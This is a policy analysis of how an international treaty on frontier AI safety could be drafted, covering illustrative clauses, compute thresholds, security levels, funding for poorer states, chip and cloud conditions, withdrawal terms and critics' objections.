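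Pathogens are a better comparison for copying, since a thief can grow more from a single vial. But unlike a virus, which spreads by itself, a model needs chips and electricity, which gives governments something to control. A software company can also release a fix in days, whereas *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that detection and countermeasures against biological threats take longer to scale up. An AI model that helped someone make a pathogen would be easy to copy, and defences against the pathogen would be slow to scale up.

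Companies lead AI development, which weakens both comparisons. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and ran the largest biological programmes, so a treaty could bind the main actors directly. A state that signs an AI treaty has to control companies that may be richer than its regulator and can move staff or data abroad.

Hatz still finds nuclear history useful, partly for its failures. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement among a few leading states could meet the same objection from every state outside it, even if those few are the right ones to bind first.

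### Which states each hazard involves

| Hazard | Who decides the outcome | States that need a binding minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported incidents | The state or company that knows, unless someone else notices | All |
| Criminal use of published models | The states where criminals can operate most freely | All |
| Theft of the most capable weights | The worst-defended holder | A few now, and any state that later hosts such weights |
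| Unsafe development of leading models | The least careful leading developer | The United States and China first, then others as they catch up |
| Publication of dangerous weights | The most willing developer able to publish | Disputed: two states may be enough today, and people disagree about which models are too dangerous |
| Distillation | The model provider that is easiest to copy from | Disputed: a few states host the providers, but copiers can work from anywhere |
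| Slow installation of software fixes | Mostly each user | Disputed: it depends on how far attackers use one victim to reach others |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | The most capable team | None |

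## Drafting a binding minimum for AI safety

A treaty clause on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, has to combine a light duty for every state with a heavier one for the few that hold such models. Any state may need to warn others about a dangerous AI incident, but only states with powerful models need to protect them from theft. The three versions below are illustrations that no government has proposed.

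### One clause in three versions

An encouraging version, in the style of the BWC Working Group draft on biological weapons, might read:

> States Parties are encouraged to strengthen the security of frontier AI models on their territory and their readiness for serious AI incidents, including by establishing national contact points and sharing good practice on a voluntary basis.

A qualified version, modelled on the 2005 Amendment on nuclear security, uses a firmer verb and then softens it:

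> Each State Party shall establish, implement and maintain an appropriate regime to protect frontier AI models under its jurisdiction and to respond to serious AI incidents. It shall, insofar as is reasonable and practicable, apply the principles in the Annex, under which a State should license developers, test their defences and rehearse its response.

A binding minimum needs more words, because it has to settle who judges, who pays and what follows a failure:

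> 1. Within 18 months of joining, each State Party shall have an office that answers incident warnings within one hour, day or night. The office shall have legal power to order a company to preserve records or disconnect an AI system. Within 48 hours of learning of a serious incident, it shall warn any State that the incident could harm.
> 2. A State Party on whose territory anyone trains or stores a covered model shall ensure that the holder meets the security level in the Annex.
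> 3. Outside experts shall evaluate each State Party within two years of its joining and every three years after that. They shall publish a pass or fail on each requirement and keep the details of weaknesses confidential. A State that refuses them entry fails.
> 4. States Parties shall finance a fund through fixed shares. A State that asks the fund for help, and accepts it, is not in breach of paragraph 1 until 12 months after the help arrives.
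> 5. If a State Party has not corrected a failure within 12 months, the others shall stop supplying it with the chips and cloud computing listed in the Annex until it passes.
> 6. No State Party may make a reservation to this Article.

The annex would hold the details that go out of date fastest.

| Term | Illustrative rule in the annex |
|---|---|
| Covered model | An unpublished model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, or that government testers find equally dangerous |
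| Security level | At first, RAND's level 3, against criminal gangs and disloyal staff; after three years, level 4, against routine operations by the most capable states |
| Proof of security | A yearly mock attack by a team independent of the company |
| Proof of readiness | Two unannounced calls a year, each of which must reach an official with power to act |
| Listed supplies | Orders of more than 1,000 advanced AI chips, or the same capacity rented through the cloud |

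A government that dislikes the treaty and a government that lacks money would have different options under each version.

| Version | A reluctant state with a leading developer | A poor state with no such developer |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Do nothing and comply | Do nothing and comply, with no right to help |
| Qualified | Pass a short law, name an authority and argue that mock attacks are impracticable | Pass the same law and leave the office unstaffed |
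| Binding | Comply, fail in public and risk losing supplies, or refuse to join | Open the office with the fund's help, and owe nothing on model security until it hosts a covered model |

The qualified version is worst for the poor state, since it creates a legal duty without providing any money to meet it. The binding version's main weakness is that a reluctant state can refuse to join. If that state hosts a leading developer, the binding version may protect everyone less than a weaker clause that the state would have signed and partly obeyed.

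### Which states owe the heavier duty

Most proposals sort developers by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper's proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let government AI safety institutes set the threshold. The institutes would test models above it during development, and a state would have to pause any project whose risk the institutes judged unacceptable. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management.

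Training compute appeals to drafters as a threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and governments can count chips. But it measures danger only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a treaty that still set its threshold at 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

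A second trigger based on test results would catch some of these cheaper models, including those that copy a stronger model's answers. But a test can miss an ability, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as acknowledging that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The heavier duty should also apply to states where a copy of a model is stored. If it covered only states with their own developers, it would leave out an American model stored in a Gulf data centre.

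The illustrative annex covers only unpublished models, because no one can protect weights that anyone may download. A developer could therefore escape the security duty by publishing its model's weights. Drafters would need a separate rule to close this gap, such as compulsory testing before publication, but governments disagree much more about publication than about theft.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would use compute thresholds far more drastically, to stop progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, would have broken the ban, since its training took about 4 × 10²⁴. The agreement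 would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

The limits are this low because the institute believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. A government that does not share this belief has little reason to accept them, but it may still want to keep rivals and criminals from stealing its companies' models. The security minimum requires less and could win support from both kinds of government.

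### Who may change the annex

A technical annex that needs every parliament's approval will soon be useless. The IAEA's recommendations on nuclear security do not need ratification, yet they have gone 15 years without a revision. Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion that governments revise compute thresholds every couple of months.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. The draft accompanies a 2025 book that makes the same case as the institute's agreement. The head of a new agency could change a threshold at once if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of 15 states approved it. Council members would first try to reach consensus, but after 24 hours a simple majority of those voting would decide.

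Ten members would be enough for a quorum, so six votes could lower the permitted scale of training for the whole world. The United States and China would each have a seat but no veto, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to this. Scher and colleagues instead put the two countries in charge of a small executive council that could admit others later. This arrangement better reflects where power lies, but every other government would be accepting rules that two rivals could rewrite.

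As a compromise, the treaty could let a panel of safety institutes move the compute threshold within a stated range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and raise the security level by one step. Larger changes would need a two-thirds vote of the parties. States would know when they signed the strictest requirements the panel could impose, and no single government could block changes to the annex. States would still be trusting experts with a decision that could cost their companies billions, so the panel should have to publish its reasons.

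### How many states must join first

A membership threshold delays a treaty's entry into force until enough states have ratified it, but it also means that no government has to bear the burden alone. The nuclear Amendment's threshold kept rising as more states joined the parent treaty, so an AI treaty should at least require a fixed number of ratifications.

Requiring specific states to ratify before a treaty takes effect is even riskier. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not ratified it.

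Drafters could instead have the treaty take effect once its members together hold a given share of the world's AI computing power, but the right share is hard to set. Suppose the United States holds 72 per cent of the total and China 10 per cent, in line with Epoch AI's estimates for recent additions. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty could take effect without China. A threshold above 90 per cent would require China, but it would also let other countries block the treaty if they held just over 10 per cent between them. If the security duty is pointless without both the United States and China, it is simpler to name just those two as required members.

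Starting with a small group avoids much of this delay. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) recommend that some governments begin among themselves while wider talks continue. They argue that a smaller club may also make agreement easier in the wider talks, since its members have an alternative to a wider agreement. Weber's experiments with slowly growing groups also support starting small.

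How long a small group of countries can protect anyone depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, they estimate that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A security standard is less fragile than a pause because a company can guard its models well and keep improving them.

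The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, which suggests where they might start. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that mistrust was still an obstacle to cooperation, and according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. An office that takes calls about incidents would suit the current level of trust much better than inspections, and other states could join that part of the treaty from the first day.

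Countries outside a founding group may resent rules they did not write. Trager and colleagues suggest giving seats on the governing board to states without advanced AI industries. They also warn that a quarrelsome board could leave the organization unable to act.

### What a dollar buys at home and abroad

Even a modest incident office needs at least five people working 40 hours a week to keep one desk staffed around the clock, not counting cover for holidays and illness. If an office with two desks, legal staff and equipment costs $1 million a year, offices in 100 poor countries would cost $100 million a year. Under a fixed scale of contributions, a country with a 20 per cent share would pay $20 million of that.

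Trager and colleagues propose an international organization that would monitor firms for any state that asked. This would make regulating companies less expensive, since small countries would not each have to hire scarce specialists. The regional safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues mention could serve the same purpose. Neither could entirely replace the national office, because only the state can order a company on its territory to switch something off.

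A rich state can also gain more by paying for another country's security than by paying for its own. Suppose a rich state and a weak one each store a copy of the same powerful model. Each year, thieves have a 2 per cent chance of stealing it from the rich state and a 20 per cent chance of stealing it from the weak one, and the two risks are independent. A theft from either would cost the rich state $10 billion, and a second theft would add nothing to that cost. Spending $100 million would halve the risk in either place for a year.

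| Where the $100 million goes | Chance of theft at home | Chance of theft in the weak state | Chance of at least one theft | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2% | 20% | 21.6% | None |
| Home | 1% | 20% | 20.8% | $80 million |
| The weak state | 2% | 10% | 11.8% | $980 million |

In this example, spending abroad would return almost ten times its cost, while spending at home would return less than it cost. Even if corruption or poor planning wiped out nine-tenths of the aid's effect, the aid would still avoid a loss of $98 million, slightly more than the same sum would avoid if spent at home.

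The answer would change if the weak state held only an older model, whose theft would do a twentieth of the damage. The rich state would then achieve more by spending the money at home. It could also keep the model out of the weak state, which would reduce the risk to 2 per cent at the cost of some lost business, but this would work only until a rival company offered its own model to the weak state.

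The example also shows why the fund should not rely on donations. If the $10 billion loss fell equally on ten rich states, a $100 million grant would save each of them $98 million. No state would pay for the grant alone, although it would save the ten states $980 million in total. With fixed shares, each would pay $10 million for the same $98 million benefit.

### Chips and cloud services as the condition

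AI chips are the obvious thing to withhold from a state that fails to meet the minimum, as Belfield proposes. Under the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members.

Trager and colleagues propose the scheme closest to the aviation system. An international organization would certify states, and each state would license its own companies. Certified states would refuse to export AI chips to uncertified ones or to import products with AI from those states in their supply chains. To keep its certificate, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, whereas ordinary sanctions require governments to find the political will each time.

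The same import rule could make the system collapse quickly. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow, because certified states would suddenly have to restrict trade with one of their most important partners. The rule also looks very hard to apply, because almost any product may soon involve AI somewhere in its design or manufacture, and a customs officer cannot see which model a supplier used.

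The condition should cover cloud services as well as chips, because a state that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad. Cloud services also give faster leverage, since a provider can close an account the same day, while chips already delivered keep working after an export ban. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud providers to check who their large customers are and report how much computing they use, much as banks do with payments. Without such checks, a developer in a state that fails to meet the minimum could rent capacity through a shell company.

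The condition on chip access is weakest against the states that matter most for theft. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so nobody can credibly threaten to cut off the United States. China makes some of its own chips and smuggles in others, and years of American export controls have given it good reason to make more. The realistic incentive for these two states is reciprocity, with each improving its security on the understanding that the other does too. Conditional chip access would work better on the growing number of countries that import chips to build large data centres.

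Cutting off a poor country's computing power could do more harm than the missing office that the cutoff was meant to correct. The illustrative annex therefore restricts only large orders, and the fund must help the country before any restriction applies. A hospital could keep using AI even if its government failed every test.

### Opting out and leaving

Generous opt-outs helped keep nearly every state inside the health regulations, but a security minimum cannot protect the other parties if a host state can opt out. One possible compromise follows aviation's approach. A host could declare that it would keep a lower standard, and the other parties would then forbid their companies to store covered models there. This would let a reluctant state join to receive incident warnings, but it would not protect models built by that state's own companies.

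Exit is harder to limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

Finke proposes a five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. During that time, a new organization would work out what should count as adequate preparation for more powerful AI. If members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

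Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. Finke chose it because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would drop the exit clause.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could use sabotage or military force. A great power that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips before leaving, so the rule would probably bind only states that others could coerce anyway.

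A security minimum can allow a longer notice period for withdrawal than a cap on development, because it does not require members to give up a lead while an outsider catches up. It also does not need to be backed by a military threat. Twelve months' notice would give companies time to move their models out of the departing country, and the restrictions on chips and cloud services could begin the day it left.

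### The critics' case

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They object that governments could verify compliance only with deep access to companies' models, data and code, which rivals would never grant.

That is a serious problem for a treaty requiring AI to be "aligned" with agreed values. Scher and colleagues reply that their own agreement would mainly track chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, but they concede that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines. A security and response minimum needs much less access, because an evaluator can time an emergency call and watch a mock attack without seeing the code or copying the weights.

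Foreign evaluators might still learn how to break in. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire secrets. They would keep foreign evaluators at a distance by having national regulators deal with companies while the international body examines the regulators. But a timid or captured regulator could then hide a company's failings between evaluations.

McBride and Thierer think that authoritarian governments are unlikely to join such a treaty, and that states break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. If the United States accepted limits, they argue, its rivals would catch up or pull ahead. This argument is strongest against caps on training, where a state that stayed out of the treaty or secretly cheated could gain a decisive lead. A state that ignores a security standard mainly makes its own companies' models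 easier to steal. The United States would lose little by protecting its models while China neglected to protect its own, except that someone else might steal the Chinese models.

American and Chinese intelligence services presumably want to get into each other's AI companies, so each government benefits from the other's poor defences. The two governments may agree fairly easily on level 3, which is meant to keep out criminals and terrorists. They have much less reason to help each other reach level 4, which would shut out their own spies, so the illustrative clause would probably meet its strongest opposition there.

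McBride and Thierer also think that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. They point out that people disagree about what a safe or fair model is, even within one country. They criticize the Council of Europe's AI convention for broad principles with little clarity about how to carry them out. That criticism is fair, but it also counts against permissive drafting. A clause requiring a staffed office and a yearly mock attack avoids the dispute about values.

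Some technical rules would certainly be premature. A draft standard for the highest level of security appeared only in May 2026, and making it compulsory now could lock in mistakes. An AI treaty need not wait to include measures that governments already understand, such as the round-the-clock contact points that the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention has required since 2004. The treaty could add stricter security levels as companies show that they can meet them.
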